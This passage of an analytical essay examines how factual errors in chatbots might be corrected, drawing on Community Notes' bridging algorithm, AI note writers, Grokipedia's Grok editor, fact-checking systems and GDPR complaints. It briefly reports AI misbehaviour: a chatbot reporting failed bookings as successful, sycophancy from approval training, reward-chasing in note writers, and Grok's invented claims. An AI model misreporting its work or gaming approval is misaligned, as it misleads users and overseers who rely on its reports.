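$$\sum_{(u,n)} \Big[ e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2) \Big]$$

over all the ratings that people have given. Here $e_{un}$ is the prediction error, the actual rating minus the predicted one. The other terms, called regularisation, penalise large values. Wojcik and colleagues chose the weights 0.15 and 0.03, so a large intercept costs five times as much as an equally large factor. The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can, and a note's intercept reflects mainly the support that viewpoint can't explain. X usually displays a note if its intercept is above 0.40.

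In a small example, one political side is at −1 and the other at +1, and the global average plus each rater's intercept is 0.3. Three notes get ten ratings each.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note's factor | Note's intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters from side +1, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.57 | 0.11 | Hidden |
| Five raters from each side, four of each five "helpful" | 80% | 0 | 0.43 | Shown |
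| Five from side +1, all "helpful"; five from side −1, all "not helpful" | 50% | 0.49 | 0.17 | Hidden |

In the first row, the ratings are 0.7 above the 0.3 the model would otherwise predict. All the raters are at +1, so the factor and the intercept can account for this gap equally well, but the penalty on the factor is a fifth as large, so the factor accounts for five times as much of the gap. A thousand more supporters from the same side would hardly change the score. In the second row, changing the factor doesn't improve the fit, because any value that raised the predictions for one side would lower them for the other. The intercept has to account for the support and ends up above the threshold. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have displayed the first note and kept the second hidden.

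The 2022 version ran this calculation twice. After the first run, it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with note writers who had poor records. This cut roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the filter measured people against the group's own verdicts, so it could exclude people who were right when the group was wrong.

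### Most notes never get a verdict

By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and given 126.9 million ratings. Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9% of the notes had the status "helpful", 4.0% had the status "not helpful" and 88.1% still needed more ratings, even though about 60% of individual ratings were "helpful". Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 88.5% of notes were unresolved in data from July 2025.

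These figures don't measure how many good corrections X hides. Some notes are poor, some defend the post, and some never get five ratings. A post may also have several proposed notes when it needs only one. But counting posts instead of notes gives a similar result. The totals in Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' study imply that only about 10.5% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. On about 69% of posts with more than one note, the note writers disagreed about whether the post was misleading.

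*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024, and suggests that writers may give up if most of their notes never appear. A shortage of raters is now part of the problem. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The total number of ratings stayed about the same, so each note received 35% fewer. AI-written notes may widen this gap between notes and ratings.

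Some corrections also take more work to rate than others. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' aversion to effort could undermine the programme. Anyone can quickly check a note about a doctored photograph against the original. A contributor rating the note on simulant D2 would have to open a regulation, find the right point in an annex and compare it with the corrigendum. Such a note could easily go two weeks without five careful ratings.

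Reusing notes that raters have already approved can save them time. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had helpful notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky, another social network. They then built a program to match notes to new posts, using an OpenAI model for the final decision. In a separate test, 72.6% of its matches were right. In one failure, a post referred only to "that guy", and the model filled in the name from the note and wrongly matched the note to the post. A correction to a chatbot's answer would need the same kind of matching, since users will ask about simulant D2 in many ways, and some similar questions will be about a different simulant or an earlier version of the rule.

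### Why the average delay is so long

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that posts got their first helpful note after a median of 15.3 hours but a mean of 65.7 hours. The mean is much higher because a few notes arrive extremely late, so the median is a better guide to what happens to a typical post.

For notes that succeed, most of the average delay comes before anyone writes the note, so bridging is not the main cause. Once written, these notes took a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7 to be rated helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) also found that the longer wait came first for about 30,000 notes on health, with a median of 10.4 hours until someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 until it got a verdict. These times exclude notes that never got a verdict, which made up 87.9% of the health notes.

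### Effects on what people share and believe

Displayed notes reduce sharing. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, compared posts with a displayed note to similar posts without one. Reposts fell by 61.2% on average after the note appeared, though the effect was weaker for political posts and for accounts with many followers. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used a different method on posts from spring 2023 and estimated that reposts fell by 46.1%.

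The effect over a post's whole life is much smaller, at 14.9% in the first study and 11.6% in the second, because most sharing happens before the note appears. Posts in Chuai and colleagues' data typically took about six hours to collect half the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. The researchers estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%.

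This limit matters less for a chatbot. A viral post does most of its damage on the first day, but packaging makers may ask about simulant D2 at a steady rate for years. Taking three days to approve a correction would do little harm, especially if the developer then needs weeks or months to change the weights.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the effect of notes on belief, separately from sharing, in surveys of Twitter users. In one survey, people who saw a post with a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw only the post. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule, the same as for all the notes in that survey. Bridging also improved Republicans' ratings of the notes by about ten percentage points and Democrats' ratings by about three. The researchers were Twitter employees and used this survey to pick the algorithm, which tends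 to make the chosen algorithm look better than it is. In a later survey, which also included some notes that scored too low for public display, the reduction was 26%.

### Whether agreement tracks truth

These surveys measured persuasion, so a false note that led readers to reject a true claim would have scored just as well. The notes' accuracy has to be checked separately. A team led by researchers at UC San Diego checked notes on COVID-19 vaccines from the first year after the feature's wider launch in December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, examined a random sample of 205 notes, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that they judged 97.5% of the notes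 entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

This is strong evidence about those notes, but they typically dealt with obvious misinformation, and more than a third addressed conspiracy theories. A contributor needs much less expertise to reject a conspiracy theory than to say which of two published versions of a rule applies. The study also couldn't measure how many accurate notes nobody saw.

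Agreement between opposed groups should be informative. Suppose that members of each side tend to make the same mistakes, so that each side counts as one voter, and that each side is right about 70% of notes. If the two sides err independently, and a note is initially as likely to be right as wrong, approval from both makes it 84% likely to be right. If only one side votes, its approval makes the note 70% likely to be right, however many members vote. But the two sides won't err independently if they rely on the same source.

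A note's evidence is not an input to the model, so sources affect the score only if they affect the raters. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that contributors rate notes as more helpful when they cite unbiased sources. Contributors also depend on professional fact-checkers, reportedly citing them in about a third of notes. But because "helpful" covers more than accuracy, people may mark down a well-sourced note for being badly written or sounding combative, as Wojcik and colleagues point out. A company that collected votes on corrections could avoid some of this problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether the cited document supports the correction.

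### The case against hiding divisive notes

Bridging gives each side something close to a veto. A note that everyone on one side rejects scores 0.17, as in the third row of the table. A partisan slogan would get that score, and so would a true, well-sourced statement that one side refuses to accept, because the model can't distinguish between notes with identical ratings. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite researchers who argue that the system can't moderate the most polarised content, perhaps by design. Readers may need corrections most on this content.

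Simulations give some idea of how many helpful notes the system could miss, because the researcher decides in advance which notes are helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the algorithm on more than fifteen thousand simulated datasets. Under assumptions the paper calls reasonable, many helpful notes went unpublished, and the overall quality of the published notes could be low. The results depend on how biased the simulated raters are, so they don't measure how often X fails to publish helpful notes.

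Wojcik and colleagues chose to hide some good notes to show fewer bad ones, because they thought poor notes would put the community and Twitter's reputation at risk. This is sensible for a system that attaches public criticism to other people's posts. A wrong note misinforms readers and discredits someone who was right, whereas hiding a note only leaves readers as informed as they were before. If X displayed one side's notes without the other side's support, many readers might also stop trusting the other notes.

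The argument is weaker for a chatbot. When X hides a true note, it leaves someone else's claim uncorrected, whereas a developer that sets aside a true correction leaves its own product giving the wrong answer to everyone who asks. The developer could have the model describe both positions, as a Wikipedia article does, but that would be a poor answer to someone asking whether a safety test is mandatory.

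### Coordinated ratings

Bridging makes some kinds of cheating harder. On Stack Overflow, a voting ring can raise a score by adding votes, but adding votes from one side does little to help a Community Note. A group promoting a bad note has to pose as people who disagree with each other.

Selvam and colleagues used X's published data to simulate how well a coordinated group could lift notes over the display threshold. Of the notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% over the threshold. Under a narrower assumption about the accounts involved, the figure was 7.0%. Notes just under the threshold were the easiest to lift, and the group could not lift any note that scored low enough to count as unhelpful. The researchers also found that in unusual cases a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which no voting system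 should allow.

Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was previously an intern on the same team. They know the system well and could act on what they found, but they also have an interest in presenting the problem as under control. The simulation covered only the core model. As further safeguards, X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. New raters may also vote down a bad note once its display draws attention to it.

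As part of the study, X added another check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings X requested from contributors. X withholds the note if the result differs too much from the ordinary score. Because X chooses which notes to ask about, a group can't pick the ones its members rate for this check. A company could do the same with corrections to a chatbot by sending each one to randomly chosen reviewers.

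Groups can also try to hide a good note, which takes less disguise because a note needs support from both sides to stay up. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine that was rated helpful about three hours after it was proposed. The original poster then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to rate it as not helpful, and after about a day it lost its status. The appeal may not have been the cause, since ordinary ratings can also change a note's status. But Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in which this channel or another urged its subscribers to rate notes.

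### Questions without a political divide

People don't divide by party over most of the facts they check with a chatbot, such as the melting point of lead. If both sides rate a note the same way, its factor is close to zero and its score depends on the average rating. In the example above, with equal numbers from each side, a note would pass if more than 76% of its ratings were "helpful". Bridging then amounts to a supermajority vote and has the same weaknesses.

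Suppose ten volunteers, five from each side, rate a note stating that the D2 test is optional. Eight of them, four from each side, rate it helpful because they all looked up the same text, Regulation 10/2011 as first published. The other two know about the corrigendum and don't rate the note helpful. This is the second row of the table, so the false note scores 0.43 and goes on display.

Bridging can even do harm here. Suppose the note correctly states that the test is mandatory, and its only raters are ten packaging engineers who all know the corrigendum and share their politics. All ten rate it helpful, but the note scores 0.11, as in the first row, and stays hidden until people with other politics rate it. The engineers' politics have nothing to do with the test, but the model can't infer that from ten ratings on one side.

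People on the same political side may disagree about a technical rule. Packaging makers might resist a costly test that food-safety campaigners want, and each group could include people from the left and the right. X's model has only one scale of viewpoints, so it would probably miss this division. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one scale to avoid overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones, but expects to add more as the data grow. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second scale in 2022, and it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra scales might pick up differences in tone or humour, so a note would have to please both people who like jokes and people who don't.

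Bridging also needs a history of ratings from each person. Wojcik and colleagues left out raters with fewer than ten ratings because the model couldn't estimate their viewpoints reliably. A developer could ask a standing panel of reviewers to rate corrections on many subjects, then see which subjects divide the panel. It could then require reviewers on opposing sides to agree on corrections about elections or immigration. For corrections about food-contact rules, knowing which document each reviewer read would help more.

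## Dividing proposing and deciding between people and AI

Proposing a correction and deciding whether to accept it are separate jobs, and an AI can do either. On Community Notes, AI programs now write many notes, while volunteers' ratings still determine which ones X displays. On Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopaedia that opened in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, readers suggest changes and a language model called Grok accepts or rejects them. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, runs both systems.

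### How an AI earns the right to propose notes

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. Anyone can build one, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X sends each writer posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok in a reply whether the post is true. A new writer must pass three automatic tests before volunteers rate its notes. After that, its success rate determines how many notes it may submit.

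| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Entry test: links | At least 95% of its last 50 notes have working links |
| Entry test: abuse | A classifier clears at least 98% of them of harassment and abuse |
| Entry test: relevance and tone | At least 30% score above the bottom fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% score below the bottom twentieth |
| Daily quota | 50 notes at a hit rate of 10%, rising to a maximum of 500 at 20% |
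| Access to larger feeds of posts | At least 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, and no more than 10% of notes with the status "not helpful" |

X calculates a writer's hit rate over 14 days by subtracting the number of unhelpful notes from the number of helpful ones and dividing by the writer's total notes, excluding undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 15 helpful and 3 unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 12%. Human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful on the same basis, a hit rate of 1.4%, so an AI that did no better would not qualify for the larger feeds. Of the 65 accounts that began the entry tests, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June 2026.

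None of the three entry tests checks whether a note is true. The third uses a small language model to predict whether raters will think the note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. A neutral note that wrongly says the simulant D2 test is optional, with a working link to Regulation 10/2011 as first published, could pass all three, so the raters would have to catch the error.

### X's own writer

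The largest AI writer is X's own, the Community Writer. It faces the same tests and quotas as the others, and X has published its code. Miller and colleagues describe four stages:

1. A model estimates how likely each post is to end up with a helpful note, using features such as its views, its reposts and its author's history.
2. Two versions of Grok search for evidence and draft notes, or decline to write one.
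3. Other models reject drafts that they expect to fail. One compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. Another checks notes on posts with pictures or video against screenshots of the cited pages.
4. Once volunteers start rating a note, a program checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

The selection removes most posts. In four weeks of June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The first stage kept 116,649, the writer submitted notes on 8,981, and 946 got a helpful note from the writer.

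Over those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes that reached helpful status, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. People still covered posts that AI missed. Of the posts with a helpful note, 30% had only human-written proposals and 42% had only AI-written ones. According to X's figures, the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, partly because of AI writers.

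The share of ratings is low partly because deleted notes stop collecting ratings, while other writers' weak notes can keep taking up volunteers' time. Deleted notes still count against the writer's hit rate, so deleting failures doesn't exclude them from the quota system. Miller and colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, and their evaluation measures ratings, speed and views rather than accuracy.

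Volunteers also don't decide everything, because the program can withdraw a note after three ratings if it predicts later ratings with enough confidence. If the first three people to rate a correct note about simulant D2 had all looked up the uncorrected regulation, the note might disappear before anyone who knew about the corrigendum could rate it. The first stage removes other corrections even earlier. A note effectively needs ten ratings to reach helpful status, so the model learns to skip posts that few people will see. A company that rewarded AI proposers this way would get many corrections to popular errors and few to errors like the one about simulant D2.

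### Evaluations from outside X

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, covers September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. Part of this gap exists because 17.6% of human notes said that the post was not misleading. X doesn't display such notes, and its rules don't let AI writers submit them. Without them, the human rate would be about 10.8%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already questioned.

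In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI writer for three months and collected 1,614 of its notes and 1,332 human ones. This time the human notes did better, with 18.02% reaching helpful status against 13.07% of the AI notes.

Timing explains at least some of the difference. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had questioned them, so about two thirds of the human notes came first on posts with both kinds of note. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the bridging formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but the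 shares of each that reached helpful status did not differ significantly.

The analysis of individual ratings also favoured the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, and right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. The advantage was larger for posts on health and conspiracy theories, where established sources exist, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated content. These results measure how people judged the notes, so they are weak evidence about accuracy.

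Even when AI writes the notes, judging them takes a lot of human work. R Street calculates that volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI-written note that X displayed, and 908 for every human-written one. A developer could manage with far fewer ratings if it assigned corrections to a panel instead of waiting for volunteers to come across them, but it would still have to recruit the panel.

AI has also concentrated note writing among a few contributors. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator. X's own AI writer uses several accounts, so these contributors may have fewer than eight owners. A model that has learned a false belief can repeat it in hundreds of notes, and raters have to catch the error in each one.

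### Notes that people and AI write together

Since February 2026, X has also let people and Grok work on the same note. Grok drafts it, contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to revise it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of these notes written up to 5 May. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. The notes generally improved with revision, and improved most when a suggestion challenged the previous draft's main claim.

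These notes still reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone. Too few people took part, and the researchers could measure the effect of adopted suggestions in only 285 revisions. The joint notes also tended to be on posts that had attracted no other notes, so their low success rate may partly reflect a lack of interest in the posts.

The packaging engineer would probably find this arrangement easier than writing a note from scratch, because Grok could find the regulation and draft the text, and the engineer would only need to point out the corrigendum. But Grok would then have to identify the suggestion as correct, and enough other people would have to rate the new version.

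### What training on approval may reward

One of the two Grok versions in X's writer was further trained on Community Notes data. Miller and colleagues explain that it learns from what people previously found helpful in order to write notes they will find helpful. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but Community Notes ratings should carry less of that risk because the raters did not ask the question themselves, and a note has to satisfy people on opposing sides, so flattering one reader would achieve little.

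The training may still reward the wrong things. A model can raise its success rate by choosing errors that both sides already recognise and citing outlets that neither side dislikes. Raters who read only the note, without opening its links, can't tell a sound summary of a regulation from a plausible mistake, so both may earn the same reward. Similarly, the chatbot learned to report failed bookings as successful because users couldn't see the failures.

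X's filters would not reliably close this gap. The model that predicts whether a draft will be helpful was trained on the same ratings, so it will tend to pass whatever raters would have approved. The screenshot check is more useful because it compares the note with its source, but it covers only posts with pictures or video. X could also have specialists check a random sample of displayed notes for accuracy, and train on their verdicts as well as the ratings. UC San Diego reviewed vaccine notes in this way, but those notes dated from before X admitted AI writers.

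### Grokipedia's editor

Grokipedia readers can suggest changes to an article but can't make them. They highlight a passage and fill in a form with a summary of the change and, if they like, new text and sources. Grok decides whether to accept the suggestion and, if it does, edits the article.

Grok's rulings are not always consistent. In *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart describes two similar requests about a quotation in Musk's entry that linked the fall of Rome to low birth rates. Grok rejected a request to verify the quotation as unnecessary, then accepted a differently worded request and added the kind of information it had just declined to add. It did, however, reject repeated attempts to understate the Holocaust death toll.

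In another case, Grok contradicted itself about the same source. Charlie Savage, a *New York Times* reporter, wrote in *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026) that his Grokipedia entry described articles and events Grok had invented. A reader sent Grok his blog post and asked it to fix the errors. Grok refused, partly because the request was vague and partly because the post was self-published by someone with an interest in the outcome.

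Savage's *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026) describes the second attempt, in which the reader challenged only the claim that a critic had accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of quoting selectively from a plea agreement. The reader also cited a US Justice Department press release showing that the agreement dated from 19 August. Grok deleted the claim, and this time it described the blog post as reliable because it came from the subject of the article.

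The second request was more specific and had independent evidence, so Grok had good reason to change its ruling. But the blog post's author had the same interest both times. Grok had also put the burden of proof on the wrong person by making the reader disprove an invented accusation. Wikipedia requires a source from whoever wants to keep a claim, and none could have existed for this one. The reader could disprove the accusation only because it included a date that a public document contradicted.

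Grok also proposes changes and then decides whether to accept them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports a Tow Center analysis that found Grok had come to make more than three quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two thirds of its own and 70% of those from people, so it did not obviously favour itself. It once suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The day before, the US government had released a batch that mentioned Musk several times.

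### Thirteen thousand suggestions without an answer

In the Tow Center's data from Grokipedia's first months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson later examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). Almost all were labelled as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5% of these. The approval rate doesn't measure how many of the suggestions were true.

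Grok then stopped deciding on suggestions. On the page about ChatGPT, it approved twelve on 24 April 2026, and every later one was still "in review" when DiResta and Robertson looked. They found the same pattern on popular and obscure pages. Readers had asked Grokipedia to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public on 12 June, which anyone could confirm in minutes, but those requests were also waiting. None of the approximately 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed.

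When DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People submitted about 216 a week after April, which would explain only about 3,000 of them, so many of the rest probably dated from before the halt. xAI had given users no explanation.

DiResta and Robertson also found that the public log had become inaccurate. The log ties each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. A mass rewrite of the articles on 14 March removed many of those passages, and accepted suggestions tied to them then appeared in the log as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found." On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of the ten early suggestions that had been accepted now appeared as rejected, even though the article seemed to include their content. If the 76.5% approval rate counts relabelled suggestions as rejections, it may be too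 low.

CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok was again checking articles and processing readers' suggestions. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported that a redesign, version 0.3, added a list of the latest edits to the home page and let the live-edits page show more changes at once. These pages make current activity easier to follow, but they do not by themselves repair the old log.

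A developer that handed its corrections to an AI could avoid some of these problems by telling submitters about delays and keeping each original ruling. It would also need people who could take over if the AI stopped. Grokipedia's readers had nobody else to ask, whereas on Wikipedia another volunteer can deal with an edit that one patroller misses.

### How automated fact-checking works

An AI that decides on corrections can search for evidence instead of relying on what it has learned. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that does this in a loop. One language model splits an answer into individual claims, and the system searches for passages about each one. A second model judges whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. The system combines these judgments into a probability that the claim is true, and labels the claim true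 above 50%, false below that and unverified at exactly 50%. Another model then rewrites the answer using the evidence.

The system measures its progress by factual precision, the share of claims in answer $y$ that the sources support:

$$\Pr(y) = \frac{\text{supported claims in } y}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

The loop repeats until the precision is high enough or stops rising. In one illustration, precision rises from 0.42 to 0.93, but the new answer still contains a false claim.

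Suppose the system checks the claim that the D2 test is optional. It finds the original regulation, which supports the claim, and the corrigendum, which contradicts it. Both are official, so if the system gives them equal weight, they cancel out and the claim is unverified. If the search also finds two websites that copied the original, the system will probably accept the claim, which is wrong. The system has categories for support and contradiction but none for one document replacing another.

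Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that their system improved factual precision and outperformed rival methods. However, the component that checks claims inside the system also scored the corrected answers. If it misinterpreted a source, it could cause a wrong correction and then score that correction as right. For one test dataset, the system had also produced the reference corrections. The results are therefore better evidence that the corrected answers pass the system's own check than that they are true.

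The closest evidence on the accuracy of current chatbots with web search is the February 2026 news test by Suzgun and colleagues. Leading models did much worse when a question contained a small mistake, and a false correction similarly presents a model with a mistake. Newer models may do better, and a system that knows it is checking a correction should be more suspicious than a chatbot answering a question.

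### When a model judges corrections to its own beliefs

Any correction to a model's factual belief contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. If the same model had to judge the engineer's correction from its weights alone, it would reject the correction because it conflicts with the model's belief that the test is optional. It would reject a false correction to a true belief for the same reason, so it would keep all its learned errors along with its true beliefs.

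Grok approved most factual suggestions, so it was clearly not judging in this way. Something in the requests, their sources or its own searches must have influenced its decisions. But a model that accepts corrections too easily has the opposite problem. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted most suggestions from users, though half were wrong. The developer could make the judging model more or less willing to accept corrections, but that alone wouldn't make it better at telling true corrections from false ones.

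One possible remedy is to have a different model judge. This should help with invented answers, because two models are less likely to make up the same detail. It helps much less with errors that the models learned from the same text. Gracia's five models shared the wrong answer about simulant D2, so a panel of them without access to documents would have unanimously rejected the engineer's correction. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because it means at least one of them is wrong. A developer could send the cases where models disagree to a person.

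Requiring cited evidence addresses the circularity more directly, because the judge can check the correction against a document instead of its own belief. Gracia's models could usually do this when the passages had dates and labels, even if they had given the wrong version earlier. The developer should therefore require its judge to quote the sentence that settles the matter and say whether anything has replaced it.

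A citation is of little use if nobody opens it. Grokipedia's articles often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok", but PolitiFact found that where their text differed from Wikipedia's, the new material was often unsupported, unreferenced or misleading. It found, for example, a claim that the singer Feist's father had died in May 2021 that cited an article from 2017. Software could catch an impossible date like that, but deciding which sources the judge may trust is harder. In a Lawfare podcast, DiResta contrasted Wikipedia's public list of reputable sources with Grokipedia's use of the conspiracy website Infowars as a source in some places. If the model chooses the sources as well as reading them, its choice can bring its biases back in.

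People can also audit a random sample of the AI's rulings. Suppose the AI decides 10,000 corrections a month, and auditors recheck 300 and find 30 mistakes. The overall error rate is then probably between 7% and 14%, and the developer can use that range to judge whether the AI is good enough to keep using. But at 10% the AI has made about 1,000 mistakes, and the auditors have found only 30 of them.

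Random sampling can also miss a whole subject. If 20 of the 10,000 corrections concern food-contact rules, the sample has a 54% chance of containing none of them. The developer should therefore take extra samples from subjects where errors are dangerous, and include rejected corrections as well as accepted ones. The auditors should look for evidence themselves before they see the AI's reasoning. Otherwise they may open the link to the original regulation, find the wording the AI quoted, and confirm the AI's mistake.

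## Corrections demanded by the people an error concerns

An audit of 300 rulings will rarely include one about a particular private citizen, so errors about private people mostly come to light when those people look themselves up. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with three sons, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence, according to a complaint the privacy group Noyb (2025) filed for him. Nobody had accused Holmen of any crime. He knew at once that the story was false, and he was more certain of it than any volunteer or expert could be. But a man who had killed his children would be just as eager to get rid of the answer, and could send OpenAI the same email.

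People's motive to lie about themselves depends on the fact in question. Hardly anyone gains from a false date of birth, but someone with a fraud conviction may gain a lot if chatbots stop mentioning it. A developer can't simply take people's word about themselves, but it can't ignore them either, because often nobody else will notice the error.

### Asking without editing

Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline strongly discourages people from editing articles about themselves, their employers or their clients. They can instead post a request on the article's talk page, stating their connection and citing a source, and a volunteer with no stake in the matter decides whether to make the change. Anyone who edits for pay must disclose who is paying. Article subjects who would rather not argue in public can email a team of volunteers.

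Wikipedia's policy on living people requires editors to remove a contentious claim immediately, without waiting for a discussion, if it has no source or only a poor one. The subject may remove it too, and the limit on repeated reverts does not apply. If the murder story had appeared in a Wikipedia article, Holmen could have deleted it without proving his innocence, because no court record or newspaper supported it.

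The same policy stops subjects from removing whatever they dislike. When several reliable sources have documented a noteworthy allegation against a public figure, the article should include it even if that person objects, along with any denial.

These rules can frustrate an honest subject. In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to get Wikipedia to remove a statement about what had inspired *The Human Stain*. An administrator replied that the site needed secondary sources, even though an author is an authority on his own work. Roth then published his account in an open letter in *The New Yorker*, which editors could cite. Few people can publish a letter there, though a statement on one's own website is sometimes enough.

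### A right written for records

In the EU, people can demand corrections under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, whether or not anyone complains. Article 16 gives each person the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement.

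A bank can correct a wrong birthday by finding the entry and overwriting it, but a model's weights have no such entry. ChatGPT's story about Holmen may not have come from any stored record. It got his home town and the number of his sons right, and the rest looks invented. Noyb treats the answer itself as the inaccurate data, which avoids having to find the error inside the model.

Under Article 5, how accurate data must be depends on the purpose of the processing, so a developer could argue that a chatbot that warns of mistakes doesn't need to be as accurate as a credit register. Noyb takes OpenAI's warning about accuracy as an admission that the company can't comply with Article 5. The warning can't replace a correction, because it doesn't tell the reader which sentence is false.

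Noyb had filed its first complaint with the Austrian regulator on 29 April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to Noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name only by also blocking everything else about that person. According to the case log, Noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator tried to get the two sides to settle and later concluded that it did not have sole jurisdiction. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission in January 2025 and was still pending about 19 months after Noyb filed it.

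Holmen complained to the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025, after OpenAI had answered him with a template. Noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output, fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and pay a fine. Noyb conceded that ChatGPT had since gained web search and might be less likely to repeat the story. Web search is probably a better repair than fine-tuning, because a model that looks Holmen up will find coverage that describes the story as false. The Irish regulator had taken the lead on the case by the end of June 2025, and Noyb still listed it as pending about ten months after filing.

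A court may also overturn a fine. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### What notice did in the defamation cases

People can also sue for defamation, which broadly means a false and damaging statement of fact made to others. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A letter telling a company about an error can therefore be important evidence if the error continues.

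When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, it invented an allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group as its chief financial officer. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, reports that the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI in Walters's lawsuit on 19 May 2025. The journalist had not believed the answer, and the court held that a reasonable reader in the same position would not have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to show fault or damage. In a later case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) noted that Walters had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

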